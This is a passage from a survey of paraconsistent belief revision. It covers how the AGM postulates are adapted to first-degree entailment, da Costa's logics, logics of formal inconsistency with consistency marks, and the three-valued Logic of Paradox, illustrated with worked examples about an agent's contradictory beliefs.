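They abandon only the recovery postulate, and the example of the reader of the novel about Cleopatra shows why. If he reasons classically and satisfies recovery, then after giving up the belief that she had a child he still believes "either she had no child, or she had both a son and a daughter". When a reliable source tells him that she had a child, he regains the belief in both the son and the daughter by disjunctive syllogism. First-degree entailment blocks this inference, and no other belief he kept can restore the son and the daughter. Disjunctive syllogism, the step that produces explosion, therefore also produces the most criticised consequence of AGM contraction.

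Harper's definition of contraction fails as well. In first-degree entailment, "j or not j" is not a logical truth, since j may be neither true nor false, so an agent should be able to give it up. To do so, the Harper identity has her revise by its negation, which is equivalent to j ∧ ¬j. But that implies "j or not j", so she still believes it after the contraction.

In this system, the agent who collected p, ¬p, q and r from many sources can respond sensibly to ¬q. Since p and ¬p together do not imply q, she can replace q with ¬q and keep p, ¬p and r.

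She can do this, but nothing yet requires it. Restall and Slaney do not replace recovery with another postulate, so their contraction also lets her drop r for no reason. Later work fills this gap with relevance, the postulate for belief bases under which an agent may give up a sentence only if it helps to imply the one she is removing. Wassermann reports that with relevance in place of recovery, AGM contraction is possible in every logic that meets AGM's three basic conditions on Cn, whether or not the logic includes classical logic. She also reports that the contractions that satisfy these postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions.

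In first-degree entailment, if none of the agent's beliefs implies a basic sentence q by itself, they do not imply it together. To see why, let q be only false and let every other basic sentence be both true and false. Then every sentence that does not imply q is at least true, but q is not. So to stop believing q, the agent must give up exactly those beliefs that imply q by themselves, and she keeps p, ¬p and r. There is only one remainder for the selection function to select.

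This result is tidy partly because the logic can infer so little. The agent also keeps "q or the moon is made of glass", which she believed only because she believed q. A classical agent who held this disjunction and then learned ¬q would conclude that the moon is made of glass. She can't draw that inference, so the leftover belief does no harm, but she has no good reason to hold it.

Restall and Slaney's approach also lets an agent repair her beliefs in stages. She picks a vocabulary, makes the beliefs she can express in it the hardest to give up, and requires those beliefs to be consistent. Ana could start with her beliefs about the museum, leave her beliefs about the location of Massaguassú contradictory, and extend the vocabulary once she has found a better map. A year later, Gerhard Lakemeyer and Wolfram Lang proposed very similar postulates for a four-valued logic, but they did so to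 reduce the computation that revision takes.

### Avoiding only triviality

Wassermann explains that da Costa and Otávio Bueno adapted the AGM postulates in 1998 by replacing every mention of inconsistency with triviality. The agent then has to avoid triviality rather than inconsistency. This requirement would be empty in a logic where nothing leads to triviality. They use da Costa's hierarchy C₁, C₂, C₃, …, in which some contradictions lead to triviality and others do not.

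In C₁, a sentence p is well behaved if ¬(p ∧ ¬p) is true, which is not a logical truth in C₁. Little follows from m and ¬m alone, but everything follows if ¬(m ∧ ¬m) is added. In C₂, everything follows only if ¬(m ∧ ¬m) is also well behaved, and each later logic adds a further condition. Each logic is therefore weaker than the one before it and harder to trivialise.

The agent still has a reason to remove beliefs in some cases. If Ana believes m and has no view on whether m is well behaved, she can add ¬m and carry on. If she also believes that m is well behaved, adding ¬m would lead to K⊥, so she has to give something up. Similarly, Tanaka showed that revision in Cₙ differs from expansion only if the agent's beliefs rule out the new sentence being both true and false.

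These logics also keep more of AGM than first-degree entailment does. Middelburg notes that they can define classical negation by conjoining ¬p with the statement that p is well behaved. In Tanaka's spheres, some sentence then holds in exactly the theories where p fails, so the classical proof of recovery works again. Those who reject recovery will not see this as an advantage.

For an agent who has reached K⊥, da Costa and Bueno offer a choice between revising and moving to a weaker logic further up the hierarchy. The second option is ingenious, but it requires a belief base, not just a belief set. For example, m, ¬m and ¬(m ∧ ¬m) trivialise C₁ but not C₂, so an agent who has kept a record of these three sentences can escape triviality by moving to C₂. If she has only their closure under C₁, she believes every sentence, and moving to a weaker logic removes none of them. Da Costa and Bueno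 also give no construction for their operations, so their postulates do not determine which beliefs the agent should give up.

### Rejecting a sentence without accepting its negation

For a classical agent, to reject m is to accept ¬m. Edwin Mares separated the two in 2002. His agent has a set of sentences she accepts and a set she rejects. He replaces the requirement of consistency with coherence, meaning that the two sets must not overlap. The acceptance set is closed under the relevant logic R, though Wassermann notes that the results hold for a range of relevant logics. The rejection set is closed in the opposite direction, so it contains every sentence that entails one of its members. Someone who rejects "Pedro owns a boat" also rejects "Pedro owns a boat and keeps it in Lisbon".

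Suppose Ana accepts m and r, and rejects ¬m and g, "the moon is made of glass". She then makes two changes.

| | Accepts, with all that follows | Rejects, with all that entails it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | m, r | ¬m, g |
| After accepting ¬m | m, ¬m, r | g |
| After rejecting m | ¬m, r | m, g |

First she sees the map and accepts ¬m, so coherence requires her to stop rejecting that sentence. To keep r, she must also stop rejecting "¬m and r", which now follows from what she accepts. Nothing requires her to give up m. Her beliefs about Massaguassú are contradictory, but she still rejects the claim about the moon, which no AGM agent in K⊥ could do.

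Later she learns that her old source had invented the Portuguese location, and she rejects m, so her acceptance set has to shrink. She takes the largest subsets of it that do not imply m, selects among them as in partial meet contraction, and can keep both ¬m and r. Contracting the rejection set works the same way, except that she takes the largest subsets that contain nothing implied by the sentence she wants to stop rejecting.

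A Mares agent gives up a belief because she has come to reject it, and she need not reject it merely because she acquires a conflicting one. Four of the six basic revision postulates still hold, but vacuity and consistency fail. Separating the rejection of a belief from the acceptance of its negation seems right to me as a description of people who have heard two stories and have not yet dismissed either. But it leaves the original question largely unanswered, since the theory does not determine when evidence for ¬m is good enough to justify rejecting m.

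### Weighing consistency against other virtues

Priest's 2001 model scores each candidate set of beliefs on his criteria for a rational theory, such as consistency and explanatory power. The agent combines the scores, weighting each criterion by its importance, and removes a belief when the set without it is better overall.

For example, a physicist can accept Bohr's theory of the atom together with unrestricted Maxwell's equations, reject Bohr's theory, or keep both but exempt electrons inside atoms from Maxwell's equations.

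| Candidate | Consistency | Explanatory power | Freedom from ad hoc assumptions | Total with weights 1, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr and unrestricted Maxwell | 2 | 9 | 6 | 41 | 45 |
| Maxwell only | 10 | 3 | 8 | 35 | 55 |
| Bohr and Maxwell with an exemption | 10 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 58 |

The physicist should accept the contradiction if consistency counts for little, but restrict Maxwell's equations if it counts three times as much. Accepting the contradiction can score well on explanation only because the logic is paraconsistent.

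Every AGM revision postulate fails in this model, and Priest thinks they should. For example, success fails because a single anomalous measurement may not be worth accepting. Vacuity fails because an observation that fits the old theory may still make a rival theory the better choice. Inclusion fails because the rival may contain hypotheses that follow from neither the old beliefs nor the observation. Wassermann points out that Priest has a different kind of change in mind from AGM's, the kind that happens in a conceptual breakthrough.

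That may excuse the failures, but the model is so general that any outcome is the best one for some choice of scores and weights. Carrara and colleagues complain that paraconsistent theories of revision have always had to give up many of the postulates, give up AGM's notion of a belief set, or rely on a logic that has classical logic inside it. Priest's model is the clearest case of the first, and Mares's of the second. Da Costa's logics, in which classical negation can be defined, are a natural example of the third.

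### How little logic does AGM revision need?

*General Belief Revision*, by Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, finds that a logic needs very little for AGM revision to make sense in it. The paper assumes a set of sentences with no internal structure, not even "and" or "not", a finite set of at least two worlds, and a function that determines the worlds in which each sentence is true. It adds one condition, called Expr, which requires that for any two different worlds, some sentence is true in the first and not in the second.

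In this setting the eight postulates no longer guarantee a plausibility ordering. Horn logic, whose sentences are rules without "or" in the conclusion, gives an example. Suppose Ana believes that none of Alice, Bob and Carol went to a party, and would respond to news as follows:

- If Alice went, Bob went too and Carol did not.
- If Bob went, Carol went too and Alice did not.
- If Carol went, Alice went too and Bob did not.

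The first response ranks Alice and Bob above Alice and Carol, the second ranks Bob and Carol above Alice and Bob, and the third ranks Alice and Carol above Bob and Carol, so the ranking is circular. A classical agent would also have to respond to "exactly two of them went", and the circular ranking would then violate the postulates. Horn logic can't express that sentence, so all eight postulates hold despite the circular ranking.

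Delgrande and colleagues therefore add a ninth postulate, Acyc, which rules out such circles of any length. They also restrict the orderings so that, for every input, some set of sentences is true in exactly the most plausible worlds. With these additions, which are redundant in classical logic, they prove the representation theorem again. In Horn logic, no finite list of postulates could replace Acyc, because it needs a separate clause for each length of circle.

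Their theorem covers only revision. Many weak logics cannot express the negation of every sentence, so the Levi identity, which revises by a sentence by first contracting by its negation, cannot always be applied, and revision and contraction become separate operations. The four Darwiche and Pearl postulates for repeated revision remain compatible with the general framework, but they no longer correspond neatly to conditions on the ordering.

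This generality is of limited help with inconsistent beliefs. "Consistent" here means "true in at least one world", and vacuity takes the second of the two forms above, so revision is just expansion whenever every set of sentences has a world. Delgrande and colleagues give the example of definite clauses, which are rules whose conclusion is always a basic sentence. Setting every basic sentence to true satisfies any number of these rules, so an agent with such beliefs never has to give one up. In LP, a valuation that makes every basic sentence both true and false has the same effect.

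LP also fails an earlier test, Expr, although Delgrande and colleagues list relevance logics among the systems they cover. Suppose two valuations differ only in that m is true in the first and both true and false in the second. No sentence is at least true in the first but not in the second, because the extra falsity of m never stops a sentence from being true. Expr therefore fails, and it fails for first-degree entailment in the same way. LP satisfies Expr only with a richer language that can state that m is not both true and false, for instance one with Middelburg's added conditional and a constant for falsity. Even then, an agent who believes m and learns ¬m just believes both, unless she also believes that m is one of the sentences that can't be both true and false.

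## Can the agent mark the beliefs that must not be contradicted?

Ana's sources may disagree about whether Massaguassú is in Portugal, but she can still be sure that it isn't both in Portugal and not in Portugal. Logics of formal inconsistency (LFIs) let her express this as a belief by adding an operator ∘ to a paraconsistent logic, where ∘p means that p is consistent. Believing ∘p marks p as a sentence that must not be contradicted, because p and ¬p imply everything only when combined with ∘p.

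*Self-extensional logics of formal inconsistency* (2026) defines an LFI by three conditions:

1. For some p and q, the sentences p and ¬p together do not imply q.
2. For every p and q, the sentences ∘p, p and ¬p together imply q.
3. For some p and q, neither ∘p with p nor ∘p with ¬p implies q.

The second condition is called gentle explosion. The third rules out an operator that turns every sentence into an absurdity. With such an operator, an agent who marked any sentence would have to believe everything.

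### How a mark restores classical reasoning

The basic LFI is mbC. It has the classical axioms for "and", "or" and "if", the rule that p and "if p then q" give q, and two further axioms:

- p ∨ ¬p
- ∘p → (p → (¬p → q))

A valuation makes every sentence true or false. At least one of p and ¬p must be true, and both can be true only if ∘p is false. So if ∘m is false, a valuation can make m and ¬m both true and "the moon is made of glass" false.

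Marks also restore inferences that paraconsistent logics lose. In first-degree entailment, Ana could not get from "it is Sunday" (p) and "it is not Sunday or the museum is closed" (¬p ∨ q) to q. In mbC she can, if she also believes ∘p:

1. Suppose ¬p. Together with ∘p and p, the second axiom gives q.
2. Suppose q. Then there is nothing to prove.
3. One of the two holds, so q follows.

Walter Carnielli, Marcelo Coniglio and João Marcos proved the general result that a conclusion follows classically from some premises if and only if it follows in mbC from the same premises and suitable marks. mbC would be classical logic if ∘p were a logical truth for every p, but it has no logical truths of that form, so the agent has to decide what to mark.

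The logic also contains a second negation, ∼p, defined as "if p, then ⊥", where ⊥ is any sentence of the form q ∧ ¬q ∧ ∘q. This negation behaves classically, so the logic includes all of classical logic, as AGM requires of Cn. ∼p implies ¬p, but ¬p does not imply ∼p.

### Revision that ignores the marks

Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro (2017), in *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change*, build two systems of revision on such logics. The first, AGMp, works for any logic that extends classical logic with a paraconsistent negation for which p ∨ ¬p always holds. It gives marks no special role. The second, AGM∘, protects marked sentences from removal. Both define revision by the Levi identity with the paraconsistent negation, so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. Their postulates differ as follows:

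| Postulate | AGMp | AGM∘ |
|---|---|---|
| Success for contraction | If p is not a logical truth, then p ∉ K ÷ p. | The same, but only if ∘p ∉ K. |
| Failure for contraction | None | If ∘p ∈ K, then K ÷ p = K. |
| Non-contradiction for revision | If ¬p is not a logical truth, then ¬p ∉ K * p. | The same, but only if ∘¬p ∉ K. |
| Failure for revision | None | If ∘¬p ∈ K, then K * p = K + p. |

Both systems also require closure, inclusion and relevance for the two operations, and success and vacuity for revision. Relevance is equivalent to recovery in these logics, so the objection about the novel and Cleopatra's children applies again.

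The non-contradiction postulate keeps revision distinct from expansion. If Ana believes ¬m and learns m, she gives up ¬m, even though believing both would be harmless. Tanaka had found that in da Costa's logics, revision and expansion differ only when the agent has marked the new sentence as one that must not be contradicted. Testa and colleagues attribute this result to his construction with spheres, which satisfies the postulates but may not cover every operation that satisfies them.

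This kind of revision works because of the axiom p ∨ ¬p. Once Ana has stopped believing ¬m, adding m cannot bring ¬m back. If her remaining beliefs together with m implied ¬m, they would also imply it without m, because ¬m implies itself and either m or ¬m must be true.

She could also contract by the classical negation ∼m before adding m. That removes only what would make her beliefs trivial, so she may keep ¬m and end up believing both m and ¬m. An agent with two negations has to decide whether revision should remove the contradiction or only prevent triviality.

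### What a mark protects

Marks let AGM∘ distinguish seven attitudes to a sentence such as j, "John comes from Portugal". Several of them can apply at once.

| Attitude to j | What the agent believes |
|---|---|
| Accepted | j |
| Rejected | ¬j |
| Underdetermined | Neither j nor ¬j |
| Overdetermined | Both j and ¬j |
| Consistent | ∘j |
| Boldly accepted | j and ∘j |
| Boldly rejected | ¬j and ∘j |

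Testa and colleagues compare boldly accepted sentences to norms that nobody may remove from a legal code. Under the failure postulate, contracting by such a sentence leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

In mbC this protection has a hole. Suppose Ana boldly rejects j, so she believes ¬j and ∘j, and then learns j. AGM∘ protects ¬j only if she has marked ¬j itself, and in mbC a mark on j doesn't imply one on ¬j. So she gives up ¬j in spite of the mark. Testa and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger logic, Cbr, which adds two axioms to mbC:

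- ∘p ∨ (p ∧ ¬p)
- p ↔ ¬¬p

In Cbr, marking p also marks ¬p, and the mark ∘p is true exactly when p and ¬p are not both true.

This exposes a difficulty with AGM∘. Most people believe that a man cannot both come from Portugal and not come from Portugal, which is all ∘j means in Cbr, but they are prepared to find out that they were wrong about him. AGM∘ does not allow this, since it treats anyone who believes ∘j as unwilling ever to give up her opinion about j. AGMp does allow it, because an agent who believes j and ∘j and then learns ¬j can replace j with ¬j and keep ∘j. If every sentence ∘p were a logical truth, AGMp would be the same as AGM, whereas an AGM∘ agent could never remove any belief.

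Marking an open question has an odd effect too. Testa and colleagues give the example of someone who has no opinion on whether Poseidon exists but marks the sentence because she thinks no argument could settle the matter. If she then revises by "Poseidon exists", nothing stops her from accepting it. With Cbr as the logic, she boldly accepts it, so whichever answer she hears first becomes protected.

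### Adding first and removing afterwards

External revision fails on classical belief sets because it adds the new sentence first, which produces K⊥ whenever the input conflicts with K. With a paraconsistent negation, K + p can contain both p and ¬p without containing every sentence, so contraction can still give a useful result. Testa and colleagues define external revision of a belief set as (K + p) ÷ ¬p.

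Suppose Ana believes that it is Sunday, that the museum closes on Sundays, and that Pedro owns a boat, and she reasons in Cbr. She sees that the museum is open and adds this to her beliefs. She now believes that it is open and that it is closed, but not that the moon is made of glass. She then contracts by "the museum is closed", giving up either the belief that it is Sunday or the belief that the museum closes on Sundays. She can still believe that Pedro owns a boat. Bruno, who shares her beliefs about the museum but thinks that Pedro has no boat, can keep that belief too.

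As on bases, the new sentence is always kept, and the result is the same whether or not the agent has already added it to K. Testa and colleagues also carry over consolidation and semi-revision, which need a logic in which no contradiction is a logical truth. The usual LFIs meet this condition. But all of this requires the sentence to be unmarked. If Ana has marked "the museum is closed", adding its negation still takes her to K⊥.

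Testa and colleagues prove that, in both systems, an operation of contraction, internal revision or external revision satisfies the postulates if and only if some selection function generates it. They prove a similar theorem for consolidation. These theorems cover only the basic postulates, not the supplementary ones that the ranking of beliefs in classical AGM depends on.

In mbC, "j and c" is equivalent to "c and j", but their negations are not equivalent, so an agent may believe one negation and not the other. Since revision by a sentence begins by contracting by its negation, revising by equivalent sentences can give different results, which violates extensionality. Testa and colleagues first drop extensionality. Then, in logics where p and ¬¬p are equivalent, they restore it for sentences whose negations are also equivalent. AGM∘ also requires the relevant marks to be equivalent. Testa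 and colleagues prove the theorems again for these versions.

### Learning that a contradiction has to go

Suppose Ana believes m, ¬m and r ("Pedro owns a boat"), with all that follows from them in mbC. A geographer now tells her ∘m: the village cannot be both in Portugal and not in Portugal. She revises by this sentence, under AGMp or AGM∘, in three steps:

1. Her beliefs already imply ¬∘m. Either ∘m or ¬∘m holds, and ∘m would imply everything, including ¬∘m.
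2. To make room for ∘m, she contracts by ¬∘m. Since m and ¬m together imply it, she has to give up at least one of them.
3. She adds ∘m.

Each of the largest subsets of K that do not imply ¬∘m contains exactly one of m and ¬m, so the result depends on which subsets she selects:

| Subsets selected | Beliefs about the village afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only ones with m | m and ∘m |
| Only ones with ¬m | ¬m and ∘m |
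| Some of each | ∘m, with no opinion on m |

She can keep r in every case. The geographer has told her that the conflict must end but not how, so her selection function has to determine that.

AGM∘ gives a much worse result if Ana reasons in Cbr. An axiom of Cbr, applied to ∘m, gives ∘∘m ∨ (∘m ∧ ¬∘m). The second disjunct implies ∘m, which together with her beliefs m and ¬m implies everything, including ∘∘m. So Ana believes ∘∘m either way. Since Cbr treats a sentence and its negation alike, she also believes ∘¬∘m. The failure postulate for revision then applies, so K * ∘m is K + ∘m. This set contains m, ¬m and ∘m, so it is K⊥.

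Her old beliefs were not trivial, and the geographer's remark was reasonable. But in AGM∘ with Cbr, anyone who believes a sentence and its negation ends up believing everything if they learn that the sentence is consistent. She can avoid this by consolidating before she listens to the geographer. AGMp avoids this problem, and in Cbr it allows the same three outcomes as in the table.

### Contradictions about marked sentences

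A letter that states j ∧ ¬j sent every AGM agent to K⊥. The result now depends on what she has marked. Suppose she believes j and reasons in Cbr:

| Before the letter | AGMp | AGM∘ |
|---|---|---|
| She has not marked j | She believes j and ¬j | She believes j and ¬j |
| She has marked j | She gives up the mark and believes j and ¬j | She believes everything |

Both systems let the agent accept a contradiction in unmarked sentences while keeping her other beliefs usable, which AGM could not do. In AGM∘, however, the original problem returns for marked sentences. Neither system helps if the letter includes the mark by stating j ∧ ¬j ∧ ∘j. That sentence implies everything in any LFI, so success and closure lead to K⊥, as they did in the 1985 theory.

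AGM also guaranteed that a consistent input would get the agent out of K⊥. AGMp keeps this guarantee, with the same loss of memory. AGM∘ does not, because K⊥ contains every sentence, including a mark on every sentence. By the failure postulates, contraction and revision therefore leave K⊥ unchanged. Consolidation leaves it unchanged too. An AGM∘ agent who accepts ¬j against a marked belief in j will believe every sentence from then on.

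Testa and colleagues describe a belief set with a boldly accepted j as not revisable by ¬j, which suggests that the agent should refuse the input, as she would in Makinson's screened revision. But AGM∘ retains the success postulate, so the agent has to accept ¬j, and she cannot give up j because it is boldly accepted. A system with protected beliefs needs a way to reject inputs.

### Taking a mark back

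An agent can avoid these results if she first removes the mark. In AGM∘ she does this by contracting by ∘j, after which j is open to revision again. This works only if she has not also marked ∘j, that is, if she does not believe ∘∘j.

In *A Replacement-Enriched LFI for Epistemic Entrenchment*, Coniglio, Figallo and Testa compare the logic Cbr with the slightly stronger Cie. In Cie, ∘∘p is a logical truth, so no agent can withdraw a mark. In Cbr it is not, and they prove that even in the extended logic RCbr, described below, an agent can believe both p and ∘p without being committed to ∘∘p. Their proof uses sets of integers as truth values. For example, p gets the odd numbers and ¬p gets the even numbers together with the multiples of 3. At the number 5, p, ∘p and ¬∘p are all true, but ∘∘p is false.

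There are intermediate positions. In *A taxonomy for controlling (in)consistency*, Coniglio and Ongaratto (2026) construct a hierarchy of logics that differ in how many times one must repeat ∘ before the result is a logical truth. They describe a lawyer who calls a witness unreliable and a prosecutor who calls the lawyer's judgement unreliable. But in a detective game where players may lie only about where they are, questioning a judgement about reliability makes no sense. Combined with AGM∘, a logic from this hierarchy would determine how many layers of marks an agent can take back.

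### Ranking beliefs when equivalent sentences differ

A marked belief should rank at the top of an agent's epistemic entrenchment, alongside the logical truths. In most LFIs this idea leads to a contradiction, because these logics lack replacement, the principle that a sentence can be swapped for an equivalent one inside any other sentence. Cbr also lacks replacement. For example, Ana, reasoning in Cbr, could mark "j and c" but not "c and j".

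1. Nothing ranks above "j and c", because she has marked it.
2. "j and c" implies "c and j", and a sentence ranks at most as high as anything it implies. So nothing ranks above "c and j" either.
3. Only logical truths and marked sentences may rank at the top. But "c and j" is neither.

No entrenchment ordering exists for such a belief set. Coniglio and colleagues solve this with the logic RCbr, which adds to Cbr the rule that if p ↔ q is a logical truth, then so is ¬p ↔ ¬q. Logically equivalent sentences then have equivalent marks, because in Cbr two sentences have equivalent marks if both they and their negations are equivalent. The added rule applies only to logical equivalences, not to sentences that an agent merely believes to be equivalent.

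The conditions on entrenchment can then stay close to Gärdenfors's:

| Condition | Version for RCbr |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ s, then p ≤ s. |
| Dominance | If p implies q, or ∘q ∈ K, then p ≤ q. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p ∧ q or q ≤ p ∧ q. |
| Minimality | If K ≠ K⊥, then p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q. |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth or ∘p ∈ K. |

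The ordering determines a contraction as it does in classical AGM, except that contracting by a marked sentence removes nothing. Coniglio and colleagues prove that every such ordering yields a contraction that satisfies the basic postulates of AGM∘, one supplementary postulate and a weakened version of the other. They do not prove the converse, that every contraction satisfying these postulates comes from such an ordering.

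Minimality still has its exception for K⊥. Classical AGM allows any entrenchment ordering for K⊥, but here dominance allows only the one that ranks all sentences equally, because K⊥ contains every mark.

One of their examples concerns an anti-doping agency. It believes that a test is reliable, that the result is positive, and that a positive result on a reliable test shows a violation. It then learns that the athlete took a contaminated supplement that makes the test unreliable in this case. The agency first adds this information, so it now believes both that the test is reliable and that it isn't. It then removes the contradiction by giving up either its belief that the test is reliable or the report about the supplement, depending on its ranking. If it has marked the rule about positive results, it cannot give up that rule.

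Coniglio and colleagues conclude that if the agency stops believing that the test is reliable, it can no longer infer that there was a violation. This does not follow automatically for a closed belief set, because the set also contains the belief that there was a violation. That belief remains if "the test is and isn't reliable, or there was a violation" ranks above "the test is and isn't reliable". The agency gives it up only if the ranking reflects the fact that only the test supported the accusation, which a belief base would record automatically.

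### Explaining a surprise

RCbr also supports a different kind of change, in which the agent looks for an explanation of what she has learned. Charles Sanders Peirce called reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis abduction, and Maurice Pagnucco turned it into an AGM-style operation in 1996. Eliano (2026), in *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation*, adapts the operation to RCbr. A sentence h is a hypothesis for a fact e, given K, if three things hold:

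- K together with h implies e.
- K together with h is not trivial.
- h does not imply e by itself.

The operation applies if the agent believes neither e nor its classical negation ∼e. She considers the largest non-trivial sets that extend K and contain a hypothesis for e, selects the best of them, and keeps what those have in common. Eliano proves one representation theorem for the basic postulates and another that includes the supplementary ones, in which the agent selects by a transitive ranking. Replacement is also essential here, since equivalent facts should have the same explanations.

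Suppose Ana believes that the museum's lights are off (e) if it lost power (h), and that it did not lose power (¬h). She then sees that the lights are off. A classical agent would have to give up ¬h before adopting h. In RCbr, Ana can adopt h and keep ¬h until she finds out more, but she must then also believe ¬∘h.

A mark can itself be a hypothesis. If Ana believes "e or s" and ¬s, then ∘s explains e, because it lets her rule out s and conclude e. Eliano admits that this is controversial, since a mark should express a settled opinion, not a guess. The definition also allows hypotheses that explain nothing. If Ana believes that Pedro owns a boat, then "if Pedro owns a boat, the lights are off" counts as a hypothesis for the lights being off. It satisfies all three conditions, so the ranking of hypotheses has to exclude it.

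Eliano's operation gives marks no role of their own, though he plans a second system that will. Marks still limit the operation. If Ana has marked h and believes ¬h, adding h would make her beliefs trivial, so she can no longer consider a power cut as an explanation.

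## Can the AGM postulates be restated for a three-valued logic?

Marks add an operator to the language, and the agent has to decide where to put them. Schwind and colleagues keep to "not", "and" and "or", and reason in the Logic of Paradox (LP). They look for operators that satisfy a counterpart of every AGM postulate, including the supplementary ones, and that behave like AGM revision when the agent's beliefs are consistent. Girard and Tanaka also use LP, but they define operations on models instead of starting from the postulates.

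### Three truth values

In LP a sentence is true (1), false (0) or both (B). The values are ordered 0 < B < 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps 1 and 0 but leaves B unchanged. F. G. Asenjo first proposed a logic of this kind in his doctoral dissertation, and Priest published LP under its present name in 1979.

| p | ¬p | p ∧ q if q = 1 | p ∧ q if q = B | p ∧ q if q = 0 | p ∨ q if q = 1 | p ∨ q if q = B | p ∨ q if q = 0 |
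|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | B | B | 0 | 1 | B | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |

A world now gives each basic sentence one of the three values. For example, B10 is the world where p is both true and false, q is true and r is false. A classical world uses only the values 1 and 0. A world is a model of a sentence if it gives the sentence the value 1 or B, and premises imply a conclusion if every model of the premises is a model of the conclusion. [p] is the set of models of p, and [K] is the set of worlds that are models of every sentence in K.

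Explosion and disjunctive syllogism fail as they do in first-degree entailment, since p can have the value B while q has the value 0.

Priest thinks some sentences really are both true and false, but one can use LP without agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that the values can also stand for commitments. On that reading, B means only that the agent is committed to a sentence and to its negation.

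LP distinguishes many belief states that classical logic treats as the same. With two basic sentences, classical logic allows 16 belief sets, one of them inconsistent, while LP allows 47. Sixteen of the 47 have no classical model, so an AGM theorist would have to treat them all as K⊥.

### Why a literal translation fails

If a world gives B to every basic sentence, it gives B to every sentence, because negating B gives B and combining B with B by "and" or "or" also gives B. Every sentence therefore has a model. The same obstacle arose in Tanaka's spheres for relevant logic, where a trivial theory belonged to every sphere.

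The AGM postulates depend on the idea that some sentences cannot be true together. Katsuno and Mendelzon's second postulate, which merges inclusion and vacuity, makes K * p equal to K + p whenever K + p has a model. In the three-valued logic LP, K + p always has a model, so K * p is always K + p. An agent who believes q and learns ¬q therefore ends up believing both. The consistency postulate cannot prevent this, because every result is consistent in LP.

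Since vacuity seems to cause the trouble, one might replace it with something much weaker. Schwind and colleagues try the requirement that a tautology should change nothing, K * ⊤ = K, which hardly anyone would dispute. But the supplementary postulates have the same condition built into them. Once the condition always holds, they require K * (p ∧ q) = (K * p) + q for all p and q. Now let p be ⊤:

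1. K * (⊤ ∧ q) = (K * ⊤) + q.
2. ⊤ ∧ q is equivalent to q, so the left side is K * q.
3. K * ⊤ is K, so the right side is K + q.

Revision again amounts to just adding the sentence. Schwind and colleagues therefore keep the form of the postulates and look at expansion, which appears in Katsuno and Mendelzon's second postulate and in both supplementary postulates.

### The most classical models

If a sentence is at least true in a world, it stays at least true when a basic sentence changes from 1 or 0 to B. So the models of a belief in p ∧ q include 1B, B1 and BB as well as 11. The three extra models don't mean that the believer doubts p or q.

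Call one world less classical than another if the two differ only in that the first has B in some places where the second has 1 or 0. The representative models of K, written rep(K) here, are those models of K that are not less classical than any other model of K. With two basic sentences:

| Beliefs | All models | Representative models |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | 11, 1B, B1, BB | 11 |
| p ∧ (¬p ∨ q) | 11, 1B, B1, BB, B0 | 11, B0 |
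| p ∧ ¬p | B1, B0, BB | B1, B0 |
| No opinion | All nine worlds | 11, 10, 01, 00 |

The first two lines describe the same beliefs in classical logic but different beliefs in LP. Schwind and colleagues prove that the representative models fully determine a belief set, so working with them alone loses no information.

In classical logic, expansion keeps the agent's possible worlds that fit the new sentence. *On Paraconsistent Belief Revision in LP (Extended Abstract)* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2022) defines LP expansion, here written K ⊕ p, in the same way but with representative models only, so rep(K ⊕ p) = rep(K) ∩ [p]. If any world is left, the expansion is conclusive. Otherwise the result is, by convention, the conjunction of x ∧ ¬x for every basic sentence x, which implies everything.

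This expansion differs from K + p when, for example, someone who believes q learns ¬q. Because q is 1 in all her representative models, none of them is a model of ¬q. The expansion is therefore inconclusive, and she can infer from this that she has something to revise, which she could not infer from ordinary expansion.

In the other example, Ana believes "it is not Sunday or the museum is closed" (¬p ∨ q), so her representative models are 00, 01 and 11. She then learns that it is Sunday. LP expansion keeps only 11, the one model of p among them, so she concludes that the museum is closed. She could not conclude this from K + p, which also has the representative model B0, in which it both is and isn't Sunday and the museum is open. K + p allows B0 because B0 is less classical than 00, which she had considered possible. LP expansion discards 00 and therefore excludes B0 too.

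An agent who uses LP expansion recovers much of the classical reasoning that is invalid in LP. If she starts with no opinions, her representative models are all the classical worlds. She then reasons exactly as a classical agent would, as long as each new sentence is classically consistent with what she has already learned. K ⊕ p can therefore contain sentences that don't follow in LP from K and p together.

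Schwind and colleagues justify the definition by translating AGM's postulates for expansion. The translated postulates require the result to imply the new sentence and to have no representative models that K lacked. If K already implied the sentence, nothing changes. A belief set with fewer representative models must not end up with more after the same input, and the result must not be stronger than these conditions require. Only ⊕ satisfies the translated postulates in LP, just as only conjunction satisfies the original ones in classical logic.

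### Postulates for LP revision

With the new expansion in place, the postulates of Katsuno and Mendelzon carry over almost word for word.

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| LP1 | p ∈ K * p |
| LP2 | If K ⊕ p is conclusive, then K * p = K ⊕ p. |
| LP4 | If p and q are equivalent in LP, then K * p = K * q. |
| LP5 | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) ⊕ q |
| LP6 | If (K * p) ⊕ q is conclusive, then (K * p) ⊕ q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q). |

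The numbering skips LP3, the counterpart of the consistency postulate, which needs separate treatment.

Schwind and colleagues prove a representation theorem for this list. An operator satisfies the list if and only if some faithful assignment gives each K a total plausibility ordering of the three-valued worlds that meets two conditions. The worlds at the top are exactly those in rep(K), and the models of K * p are the most plausible worlds in [p] together with all less classical ones.

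This removes a weakness of the classical orderings. Their top level is [K], which is empty when the agent's beliefs are inconsistent, so nothing ties the ordering to what she believes. In LP, rep(K) is never empty. Each of the sixteen belief sets that classical logic identifies with K⊥ has its own top level and may have its own ordering below it.

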